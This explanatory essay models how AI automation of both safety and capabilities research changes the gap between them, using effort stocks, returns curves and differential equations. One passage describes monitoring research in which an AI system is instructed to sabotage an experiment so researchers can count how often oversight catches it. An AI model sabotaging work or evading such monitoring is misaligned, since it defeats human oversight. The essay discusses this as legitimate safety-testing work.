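# Relative returns to AI safety and capabilities research when AI automates both

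## What is being compared when AI does both kinds of research?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Safety research makes AI systems behave as intended and shows whether they do. Its largest part is alignment research, which tries to get a system to pursue the goals its developers meant it to have. The big AI companies do both kinds and now use their own AI systems for parts of each. If AI speeds up one kind more than the other, or if the same extra effort produces more progress in one, the gap between their progress changes. The worry is that a company could build a system able to do serious harm before anyone knows how to make it behave as intended.

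This has become a practical question. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company added that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

### The two kinds of work

One example of capabilities research is building reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on and gets scores for. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to build around a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone. He was speaking at a closed workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Another example is making training more efficient.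 A new training method doubles efficiency if it reaches last year's benchmark score with half the computing power, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking this gain from year to year.

On the safety side, one task is to fix a small language model that drops a correct answer as soon as the user states a different belief, a failure researchers call sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the work as finding a training method that stops this, then checking that the fix holds on a test nobody optimised for, in longer conversations, and on a bigger model, without making the model worse at other tasks. Other safety research tests a company's monitoring instead of the model. Researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and count how often the monitoring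 catches it.

Safety and capabilities research overlap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that the two are hard to tell apart from outside, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. Terminology also varies. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" for capabilities work only, while Chan and colleagues include safety and security research, so two claims about "AI R&D automation" may be about different things.

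### What it means to automate research

A research project involves coming up with an idea, designing and running an experiment, and interpreting the results. AI can automate a small part of this work or nearly all of it.

The most modest form of automation is coding help, where a person designs the experiment and an AI system writes the code. Reproducing published research falls somewhere in the middle. The system gets a paper's code and data and has to arrive at the same results, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats as a prerequisite for original research. The agents that Chen and colleagues built go further and carry out the whole research cycle. Each one reads a survey of the literature, picks a method, writes it up before seeing any result, trains the target model for about half an hour, submits it for scoring, reads the score and starts again, for up to 48 hours. People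 still decided beforehand which failures to work on and which benchmarks would count as success.

The research group Epoch AI has put these degrees on a scale from AL0 to AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0 no AI takes part. At AL3 it does large chunks of a task under close direction, at AL4 it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved. (Anthropic, which rates its own research on this scale, reports no AL5 work so far.)

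A level on that scale doesn't measure how much faster a field moves, though. Automating 90 percent of the tasks might barely help if the remaining 10 percent take most of the time, so estimating the speedup requires measuring effort.

### Effort stock, effort flow and the automation multiplier

A field's effort flow is the quality-adjusted research work it receives per year. Its effort stock is all such work so far. The automation multiplier, m, is the factor by which AI labour multiplies the flow that the field's humans would supply alone.

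Suppose a field has 100 researchers and a stock of 500 researcher-years (these numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below). Without AI, the researchers add 100 researcher-years in a year, and the stock reaches 600. If AI systems contribute work worth another 300, the flow is 400, so m is 4, and the stock reaches 900 after a year.

Although the flow has quadrupled, the stock has less than doubled. Quadrupling the stock from 500 to 2,000 researcher-years means adding 1,500, which takes 15 years without AI and three years and nine months with it. The only effect of a constant multiplier of 4 is that the field reaches any given stock in a quarter of the time. How much progress the larger stock produces depends on the returns curve, which might be logarithmic, a power law or something else.

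These definitions depend heavily on how research effort is adjusted for quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution. That is the right idea, but the number can't be observed directly. Companies can count activity instead. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organisation, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent's day were worth a full human day, m would be 4.1, but if it were worth a fifth of one, m would be about 1.6. Computing power is no better as a proxy, at least for comparing the two fields. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a great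 deal of time without needing the computing power that training a frontier model does.

### Four things people mean by "the gap"

Write C for progress in capabilities and S for progress in safety, and pretend for the moment that both come in the same units. People who talk about the gap between the fields may then have any of these in mind:

- The difference in progress, C − S.
- The ratio of progress, S/C. A higher ratio means that safety is proportionally closer.
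- The lag in calendar time, meaning how long ago capabilities stood where safety stands now.
- Safety at a given capability level. Fix a level of capability, wait until AI systems reach it, and see how far safety research has got at that moment, whatever the date.

These can easily differ. Suppose capabilities are at 20 points today and safety is at 10, and humans alone add 4 points a year to each. AI then raises the rate to 20 points a year for capabilities and 12 for safety. After one year, capabilities reach 40, which would have taken humans alone five years.

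| | Capabilities | Safety | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 years |
| One year on, with AI | 40 | 22 | 18 | 0.55 | 11 months |
| Five years on, humans only | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 2.5 years |

The table supports both optimistic and pessimistic readings of the change between today and one year on. The gap widens when measured as a difference, which nearly doubles, but narrows when measured as a ratio, which rises. The lag also falls, from two and a half years to eleven months. However, safety at capability level 40 is 22, compared with 30 on the slow path.

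The lag is the most treacherous of the lot, because it shrinks whenever everything speeds up. Had AI raised the rate of progress fivefold in both fields, capabilities would have reached 40 after one year with safety at 30, exactly the pair of numbers on the humans-only path, and yet the lag would have dropped from two and a half years to six months. Nothing about safety's position relative to capabilities would have improved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same observation about history at large: if every process accelerated uniformly, the same events would simply happen faster, and it is the uneven acceleration that changes where things end up. (Equal speed-ups in progress are not the same as equal multiplications of effort. Whether the second produces the first depends on the returns curves.)

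The difference and the ratio agree when the comparison holds capability fixed. In the two rows where capabilities are at 40, both measures favour the slow path, because C is the same in each row and only S varies. Most of the confusion comes from comparing a weaker system today with a stronger one next year.

### Why safety at a given capability level matters most for risk

A safety method has to be ready by the time the system that needs it exists. Suppose a system at capability level 40 is dangerous unless safety research has reached level 25. On the slow path, safety research reaches that level fifteen months before the system exists. On the fast path, it gets there three months after, and in the meantime the company either leaves the system switched off or runs it despite the danger. The difference, the ratio and the lag all miss this because none of them includes how much safety research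 a system at a given level requires.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, AI might make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but might also help to forecast attacks with them. If the forecasting is easier to automate than the weapons development, then automated research leaves the world with stronger defences "at any given level" of the dangerous capability, whenever that level is reached. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, in which case automation could leave the world with weaker safety measures at any given level of capability.

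Gan builds the same idea into a mathematical model of a single AI company. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down the danger at every later capability level. Slowing capabilities research therefore helps even if safety researchers work no harder, because they accumulate more knowledge before the company reaches each level.

Calendar time still matters, however. Gan separates the risk of taking a step up in capability, which is the same however long the step takes, from the risk of each month spent at a level, when a model in use has repeated chances to do damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the trade-off in the same model, where a slower company reaches each level with more knowledge but then spends more months there. Human institutions also run on calendar time. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law still needs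 two years when safety and capabilities accelerate in step. So safety at a given capability level is the best single measure of readiness, but a full account of risk must also include how long people spend at each level and how fast everyone else can react.

### Neither field has an agreed unit

Safety and capabilities research don't share a scale, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they did. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand and constrain them, but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also warn that a widening gap can leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a gap that hasn't changed in years may have been unsafe all along. This warning would apply even if both quantities had agreed measures.

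Researchers report efficiency gains in capabilities as multiples, and a field that has doubled its efficiency can double it again. Chen and colleagues measure the repair of a safety failure as the share of "headroom" closed, where headroom is the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. A model that goes from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 has closed half of its headroom. This share cannot exceed 1 and covers one known failure at a time, so subtracting it from an efficiency multiple gives a meaningless number.

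Theoretical models also lack a common unit for capability and safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that outdoes top human experts. It measures safety knowledge in units of log-hazard reduction, so each extra unit divides the hazard by about 2.7. Both scales suit their purpose, and the model works without a way to convert one into the other.

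Another problem is that some safety scores actually measure capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared common safety benchmarks with general capabilities across many chat models and found that making models more capable can raise scores on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore report progress in both fields by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

Anyone who claims that "the gap" is growing or shrinking therefore has to say which gap they mean and in what units. The four measures also differ in how much they require. The difference requires a common unit for both fields, and the ratio requires a meaningful zero on each scale. The lag requires a judgement about which level of safety counts as equal to which level of capability. Safety at a given capability level requires much less: a capability milestone that people can recognise when it arrives, and a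 way to judge which of two paths reaches it with safety research further along.

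## Why would progress grow with the logarithm or a power of effort?

Whichever gap one has in mind, AI's effect on it depends on how much progress each field gets from a larger effort stock. People who model research mostly use one of two returns curves. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the stock adds the same amount of progress, so a field that went from 10 points to 13 at the last doubling goes to 16 at the next. Under power-law returns, each doubling multiplies progress by the same factor, so the same field goes from 13 to 16.9. If E is the effort stock and P is progress, the logarithmic curve is P = a + k log E and the power law is P = c × E^α, where a, k, c and α are constants.

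### Many problems of very different difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt made the most explicit argument for the logarithm around 2014, in a series of essays on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His "law of logarithmic returns" holds that in an area with many disparate problems, returns tend to vary with the logarithm of the resources invested, "over a reasonable range". He means "law" only as in Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of computer chips doubles about every two years.

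In his model, every problem has a difficulty, which is the work needed to solve it, and a benefit. The difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Hard and easy problems have the same benefit on average, and no single problem has a far larger benefit than all the others.

Suppose researchers solve problems from easiest to hardest, regardless of benefit. We can group the problems into bands by how many researcher-years each one takes: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. If difficulties range smoothly over orders of magnitude, each band holds about the same number of problems, say ten. Clearing each band then takes about twice as much work as clearing the one before it: 15 researcher-years, then 30, 60, 120 and 240. The first four bands take 225 researcher-years in total, so the field has to slightly more than double its total effort to clear the fifth. That solves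 ten more problems, which are worth about as much as the previous ten because benefit doesn't depend on difficulty.

The logarithm depends on that last assumption. If benefits grew with the square root of difficulty, each band would be worth about 1.4 times the one before, and the same reasoning would produce a power law with an exponent of one half. If the easiest breakthroughs were also the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt concedes they sometimes are, returns would diminish faster than under the logarithm. So the same model of a field can produce either a logarithm or a power law, depending on how much we assume the hard problems are worth.

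Researchers who knew every problem's difficulty and benefit in advance would do better than easiest-first by starting with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to effort and working downwards. Cotton-Barratt argues that this changes the result less than one might expect. If difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, the ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, and in a middle stretch each tenfold band of ratios contains about the same total benefit. A band with ratios ten times lower takes ten times as much effort to yield that benefit, so the field again has to multiply its total effort by a constant factor for each equal gain in progress.

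Researchers who knew nothing at all might spread their effort equally over every open problem. They would still solve the easiest first, but they would also be making headway on all the rest, and each solved problem would free up effort for those that remain. To see how much this matters, Cotton-Barratt takes 100 equally valuable problems, the first of difficulty 1 and each 1.05 times as hard as the last. The hardest has difficulty 125, and all of them together take about 2,610 units of work. (His essay gives 2,484, which is the sum of the first 99.) Working his example through for both rules gives these numbers of solved problems:

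| Total effort | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

Easiest-first fits the logarithmic law very well here, with each doubling of effort solving 13 or 14 more problems. Best-ratio-first gives the same column because the benefits are equal. Parallel work starts far behind and then catches up, so its returns diminish more slowly than the logarithm. Between 200 and 1,000 units, the value of an extra unit should fall to a fifth under the logarithmic law, but under parallel work it falls only to about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it should halve, but it falls only by a factor of 1.4. When Cotton-Barratt doubles the number of problems to 200, so that they cover more orders of magnitude, that last factor rises to 1.9, nearly the 2 that the law predicts.

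He doubts that the distortion matters much for real research. It arises because the list of problems is fixed, so effort concentrates on fewer and fewer of them, whereas in most fields more work seems to open up more questions. Real researchers also have partial knowledge, so he expects their results to fall between those of perfect choice and those of parallel work. If both are roughly logarithmic, real results probably are too.

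### One problem of unknown difficulty

Some research goals look more like a single problem than a hundred. Cotton-Barratt mentions an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture (an old unproved claim about prime numbers), machine superintelligence and a concrete description of human values. He assumes that researchers solve each problem completely once they have put in a threshold of D units of work, and have nothing until then.

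Nobody knows D, even to the nearest order of magnitude. As a rough standard of ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulties should get more than a 30 percent chance of containing it. He then simplifies by picking a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, and treating every doubling in between as equally likely to contain D. The chance that z units of work are enough is then

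log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Say x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000. The chance of having solved the problem is 25 percent after 100 researcher-years, 50 percent after 1,000 and 75 percent after 10,000. Every doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points.

Before work starts, the estimated chance that a given researcher-year will bring success is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)), so it is inversely proportional to the work done before it. At 1,000 researcher-years, it is about 1 in 9,200. If the first 1,000 have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is higher, about 1 in 4,600, because the failure rules out the easier half of the possibilities. Cotton-Barratt also tries assuming a Pareto distribution instead, which treats all scales of difficulty alike and has no upper limit. Under that assumption, the chance that one more researcher-year succeeds after z have failed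 is a constant divided by z.

The curve for a single problem describes expected progress, while the curve for a field of many problems describes the progress researchers make. If safety research is mostly many separate problems, doubling the effort should yield a fairly predictable amount of progress. If it is mostly one problem, doubling the effort raises the chance of having the solution when it's needed, but a company with a 50 percent chance of having solved it may have no solution at all. The logarithm appears in both cases, so a planner who averages over the possibilities may not notice which one applies.

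### Steady discovery from exploding effort

Cotton-Barratt derived a prediction from a model, whereas the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had started from observations in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rose linearly with time while the resources going into science grew exponentially. If resources grow by a fixed percentage each year, their logarithm grows by a fixed amount each year. So if discoveries also rise by a fixed amount each year, they rise with the logarithm of resources.

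According to a critical notice in the journal *Dialogue*, *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), Rescher expected from this that there would be "logarithmic retardation" once economic limits stopped the growth of scientific effort. A field that has accumulated 500 researcher-years needs another 500 for its next step, then 1,000, then 2,000, so with a constant workforce each step takes twice as long as the one before.

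Rescher's explanation was the rising cost of instruments. His later article, *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), compares science to exploration outward from familiar conditions towards extreme temperatures, pressures and particle energies. Each generation of equipment makes a certain range of phenomena visible. Once scientists have made the major findings in that range, they need the next generation of equipment, which costs far more. Similarly, AI safety researchers sometimes need access to bigger models, which are more expensive.

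The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly while spending on them has grown exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt notes that running out of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, points to the linear rise in human life expectancy over 170 years and the slow improvement of weather forecasts. He concludes that measurable results are "a highly sub-linear function" of the resources committed, a description that fits both a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent.

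Linear progress from exponentially growing inputs could have other explanations. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) reports a suggestion from conference participants that only a field's best researchers make progress and they are already in it, so expanding the field adds careerists who contribute little. If so, effective effort never grew exponentially and Rescher's inference fails, because the shape of the curve depends on how one adjusts for researcher quality. History would also be a poor guide to automation, because AI workers as good as a field's best researchers wouldn't dilute it, and adding them could bring much better returns than adding people.

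Another problem is that the curve depends partly on which discoveries the researcher counts as "first-rate". Rescher held that progress slows more sharply the higher one sets the standard of quality. A reviewer of his later work on measuring knowledge, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to his use of citation frequency as a sign of importance, since authors may cite somebody at length because they think he is a charlatan.

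*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) provides the most direct test. It compares the manpower in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. A square root is a power law with an exponent of one half, so a young field that quadruples its effort doubles its progress. In a mature field, where the logarithmic law applies, quadrupling effort adds a fixed amount of progress, however much the field has already achieved.

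Mathematics followed the same pattern as physics in these data, which the explanation from instruments doesn't easily account for, because nineteenth-century mathematicians needed hardly any. Cotton-Barratt's explanation, based on the spread of problems' difficulties, applies to both fields. But Wagner-Döbler's evidence is fairly loose. The ratio between the growth of first-rate contributors and the growth of logarithmic manpower fluctuated strongly over time, and when he counted formulas, theorems and axioms instead, mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt takes the study as support for his law, but also says it's unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress. If safety research is a young field, its progress may grow more like the square root of effort than the logarithm, but two nineteenth-century disciplines are weak evidence for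 this.

### The equation that economists use

Growth economists start from the speed of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to fit an equation that Chad Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since used it for computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

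rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level the field has reached, such as how efficiently software uses computing power. L is the research labour at work at a given moment, so it corresponds to the effort flow.

The parallel-work exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. Doubling the workforce doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. The gain is smaller when people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

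The difficulty exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as the field advances. With a constant workforce, A grows by the same percentage every year if β is 0. If β is 1, A grows by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls. If β is above 1, the yearly amount also shrinks.

To get from speed to a returns curve, one adds up the progress over time. Erdil and colleagues do this and find that A^β rises in a straight line with the accumulated total of L^λ. Take λ as 1, so that this total is simply the effort stock E. Once A is well above its starting level, A^β is proportional to E, and therefore

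A is proportional to E^(1/β).

That is a power law. A β of 2 gives the square root that Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines, and with a β of 0.5, doubling the stock quadruples A. If λ is below 1, the same result holds for a stock that gives less weight to effort in crowded years.

Now take the logarithm of both sides:

log A = (1/β) × log E + a constant.

So log A grows with the logarithm of effort. Each doubling of the stock of effort adds 1/β doublings of A, however advanced the field is. The same data therefore give a power law when you plot A and logarithmic returns when you plot the number of times A has doubled.

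Moore's law shows how the apparent returns to research depend on the measure of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling every two years as it did in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially, but if each doubling counts as one step, progress has stayed at one step every two years despite far more research effort, which is exactly Rescher's pattern. Cotton-Barratt also makes this connection. If the effects of independent breakthroughs multiply, so that two halvings cut cost to a quarter, then a fixed number of breakthroughs per doubling of effort produces a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling. He suggests that essentially the same mechanism explains falling chip prices and the rising cost of new drugs, with output measured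 on a different scale.

The same thing happens with safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures safety knowledge in log-hazard units. If each doubling of safety effort adds a fixed number of these units, safety knowledge grows with the logarithm of effort, while the hazard falls as a power of effort. Whether returns seem to diminish depends on which of the two a company reports.

Erdil and colleagues suggest applying their equation to a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when research inputs do. They admit that for some measure of efficiency X, it may be unclear whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential. This choice doesn't change how much effort it takes to reach a particular milestone. If a field needs four times its present stock to build a certain system, it needs four times the stock whichever scale is used. The choice does matter when comparing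 amounts of progress, such as when subtracting safety progress from capabilities progress.

A logarithmic law in A itself, with no change of scale, is much more pessimistic. The equation approaches it only as β becomes very large. Under such a law, each unit of progress multiplies the effort needed for the next by the same factor. If that factor is two, the eleventh unit takes about a thousand times as much effort as the first. With a finite β above 1, the effort needed for each further unit also rises, but by a smaller percentage each time. At a β of 1 it stays the same, and below 1 it falls.

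### Where the curves fail

Both curves are meant to describe the middle of a field's life. The logarithm fails at the very start, because the logarithm of zero effort is minus infinity. In Cotton-Barratt's example, extending the trend of about 14 problems per doubling backwards implies that the field would have solved nothing after 20 units of work, when researchers who took the easiest problems first would have solved 14. Early returns are therefore better than the logarithm implies, which fits the square-root growth in Wagner-Döbler's young disciplines.

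At the other end, a field can run out of problems. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) treats discovery like collecting a set of cards, where the last few take longest because most draws turn up duplicates. When every item is equally hard to find, each equal stretch of searching finds the same fraction of what remains, so the share found approaches 100 percent. If the first stretch finds half of the items, doubling the total search brings the share to 75 percent, doubling again brings it to 94 percent, and the next doubling adds only about 6 points. Progress in this model isn't logarithmic for long because the items don't vary in difficulty. Progress also levels off on any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of headroom closed on a known safety failure. A whole field may never run out of problems, though. Rescher argued that inquiry never ends because each answered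 question supplies the presupposition for at least one new question (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nicholas Rescher*).

One enormous discovery also breaks the pattern. Cotton-Barratt excludes this case by assumption and recommends the single-problem model for it. *Economic returns of research* models the benefits of research with a power-law distribution, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. (This power law describes the size of discoveries, not the returns to effort.) In a simulated history, research investment lowers growth slightly in most years and then raises it in sudden bursts. A short stretch of such a history can appear to have regular cycles when it has none, and a regression on it gives different results for different periods. In software, the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers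 introduced neural networks. A smooth curve through those years describes the average well enough but would not have helped predict the jump in 2020.

Some work has a minimum scale. Cotton-Barratt considers a goal that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part known to require 1,000 units of effort. Going from 100 units to 200 then achieves nothing, and the first doubling that matters is the one that passes 1,000. Returns can also jump at a higher level of effort. If a slow but reliable method would certainly succeed at 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point instead of rising gradually. A safety technique that researchers can test only on a very large model has a minimum scale like the one in the first example, because half the necessary computing power doesn't produce half the result.

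The most serious difficulty for this question is extrapolation. A thousandfold increase in effort is about ten doublings, more than most fields have gone through in their recorded history. Suppose a field's progress went from 1 to 2 while its effort stock grew tenfold. Both a logarithmic curve and a power law can fit those two points. When the stock had grown by a factor of 3.2, the logarithm gives 1.50 and the power law 1.41, and research data are too noisy to tell which is right. After a further thousandfold increase, the logarithm gives 5 and the power law 16.

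A thousandfold increase in the yearly flow of research effort also takes time to produce a thousandfold increase in the accumulated stock. For example, a field with 100 researchers, a stock of 500 researcher-years and an automation multiplier of 1,000 adds 100,000 researcher-years in its first year. Its stock grows about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. Even this assumes that λ is 1 and that a thousand times as much labour does a thousand times as much useful work.

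The usual way of estimating returns hides that assumption. Economists often divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort, and under steady exponential growth this ratio equals λ/β. The ratio is 2 for a field with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, and also for a field with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, so the two look alike as long as effort grows steadily. But if the workforce grew 1,000-fold overnight, the growth rate would rise 1,000-fold in the first field and about 32-fold in the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states formally that the ratio of growth rates exactly equals the return to research only when progress grows at a constant rate. According to the paper, the rate probably won't stay constant if AI that improves AI pushes the field off its steady path.

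Even within the range of past experience, the fit is often poor. Erdil and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the equation should fit the data better with a measure of research effort than with λ set to 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes this test, though they rightly don't conclude that research effort is useless. So we often can't tell from the data even that effort matters, let alone whether progress would follow a logarithm or a power law at efforts hundreds of times greater than any observed.

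## If AI multiplies both efforts equally, does the gap stay the same?

Suppose AI makes safety researchers and capabilities researchers ten times as productive, starting on the same day. Capabilities reach each level sooner, but by then safety research has got exactly as far as it would have without AI. Safety at a given capability level, the measure that matters most for risk, therefore stays the same. This holds for any pair of returns curves, which is useful because nobody knows what the curves look like at very large efforts. However, it depends on some conditions that real research may not meet.

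Of the other measures of the gap, the lag gets shorter, while the difference and the ratio can rise, fall or stay the same.

### Multiplying the stocks

The easiest surge to analyse is an imaginary one, in which both fields wake up one morning with ten times their effort stock. Say that capabilities research has a stock of 4,000 researcher-years and safety research has 200. (The stocks and flows here and below are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source unless one is named.)

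Under logarithmic returns, leaving out constants, safety progress is S = a ln E_S and capabilities progress is C = b ln E_C. E_S and E_C are the two effort stocks, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b now stand for how much each field gains from a given proportional increase in its stock. If both stocks grow by a factor of k, S rises by a ln k and C rises by b ln k, so the difference C − S changes by

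(b − a) × ln k.

The gap stays the same only if capabilities and safety gain equally from each doubling of effort (a = b). If capabilities gain more, each doubling of both efforts widens the gap by the same amount.

Under power-law returns with the same exponent α in both fields, S and C both grow by a factor of k^α. Their ratio therefore stays the same while the difference grows by that factor. (With unequal exponents the ratio moves too.) This is what a tenfold increase in both stocks does when a = b = 1 and when α is one half:

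| | Safety | Capabilities | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, today | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic, both stocks × 10 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| Square root, today | 14.1 | 63.2 | 49.1 | 0.22 |
| Square root, both stocks × 10 | 44.7 | 200.0 | 155.3 | 0.22 |

The rise in the ratio under logarithmic returns is an artefact, so it isn't good news for safety. Counting effort in researcher-months instead of researcher-years adds about 2.5 to both logarithms and raises today's ratio from 0.64 to 0.72, even though the amount of research is unchanged.

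The condition a = b has a similar problem, because safety and capabilities share no unit. Nobody can say whether their slopes are equal without first deciding how much capability a given amount of safety is worth. Cotton-Barratt shows how one might estimate such a slope for medicine. If investment in medical research has grown by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy has risen by six months a decade, then each 3 percent of extra resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life, or about 14 months per doubling.

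We can always make a = b by measuring each field's progress as the logarithm of its own stock. The difference is then ln(E_C/E_S), which we call the log gap. It doesn't measure whether safety research is good enough, but it's useful for tracking how AI changes the two stocks.

### Multiplying the flows

In reality AI multiplies only the effort flow, and the old stock stays as it is.

Suppose the capabilities field has 1,000 researchers, who add 25 percent to its stock of 4,000 in a year, and the safety field has 100, who add 50 percent to its stock of 200. After one year:

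| m | Safety stock | Capabilities stock | Capabilities stock ÷ safety stock | Log gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 300 | 5,000 | 16.7 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 14,000 | 11.7 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 104,000 | 10.2 | 0.67 |

Multiplying both efforts equally therefore narrows the log gap, and a larger multiplier m narrows it more. Capabilities research starts with 20 times the stock of safety research but has only ten times the flow. As m grows, new work increasingly outweighs old work, and the ratio of the stocks moves from 20 towards 10. Since the ratio can't fall by more than half, the log gap can't narrow by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

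AI multiplies both efforts equally, so safety benefits here only because it was already growing faster in proportion to its past, as a young field might. If the percentages were swapped, so that capabilities added 50 percent a year and safety 25, the log gap would widen by the same amounts as in the table. If both fields add the same percentage, the log gap stays the same for every m.

With square-root returns, the gap in the same example narrows as a ratio but widens as a difference. The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is 0.22 today. After one year it is 0.24 without AI, 0.29 with m at 10 and 0.31 with m at 100. The difference grows from 49 today to 53, 84 and 221 in those three cases.

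From these figures, a company could truthfully report that tenfold AI labour closed the log gap three times as much in a year as it would have closed otherwise, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI had made the company's position safer. After that year its capabilities stock is 14,000 researcher-years instead of 5,000, and it has to deal with the systems that the larger stock can build.

### Why the multiplier cancels

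To compare like with like, we have to follow safety progress against capabilities progress and ignore the date. Let f be the speed at which capabilities would progress without AI and g the speed at which safety would. Both speeds can depend on how far each field has got, in any way at all. If AI multiplies both of them by m at every moment, then

dC/dt = m × f(C, S)

dS/dt = m × g(C, S).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

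dS/dC = g(C, S) / f(C, S).

The left side is the safety progress made per unit of capabilities progress. The right side contains neither m nor the date. Starting from today's position, safety at each capability level is therefore the same with AI as without it, whatever the value of m.

This proof holds for almost any positive m, including one that jumps suddenly, fluctuates, or rises as capabilities improve. Even a strong capability feedback loop therefore doesn't change the path if it multiplies both fields' efforts equally. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the returns curves either, so safety could have logarithmic returns and capabilities a power law. Because f and g can each depend on both C and S, the proof also covers spillovers, such as safety research that advances capabilities or better models that make safety research easier.

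The example shows the same thing in researcher-years. Call safety labour divided by capabilities labour the effort ratio, σ (sigma). With 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, σ is 0.1, and it remains 0.1 when AI multiplies both groups' work equally. Every researcher-year of new capabilities work then comes with a tenth of a researcher-year of new safety work:

E_S = 200 + 0.1 × (E_C − 4,000).

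Now suppose that some dangerous system takes a capabilities stock of 14,000 researcher-years to build.

| m | Time until the system exists | Safety stock at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 10 years | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1 year | 1,200 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 1,200 |

This also explains why the log gap narrows. One year with m at 10 takes both fields as far as unaided researchers would in ten years, and the log gap would have narrowed by 0.54 over those ten years too. One year with m at 100 takes them as far as a century of unaided research. The surge moves both fields further along the same path by a given date, and the log gap happens to narrow along this path.

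Gan uses a similar device for capabilities research, a "research clock" that measures time in accumulated research capacity instead of months. The clock runs faster when a company gives more computing power to research, and each reading corresponds to one level of capability. In these terms, an equal surge speeds up a single clock that both fields share.

If safety is behind when AI takes over the research, an equal speed-up will shorten the delay but leave safety behind, which is a common worry. Suppose the dangerous system needs a safety stock of 1,500 to be safe, and unaided researchers would build the system in year 10 and reach that stock in year 13. With m at 10, the three-year delay is divided by ten, to a bit under four months. With m at 100, it is 11 days.

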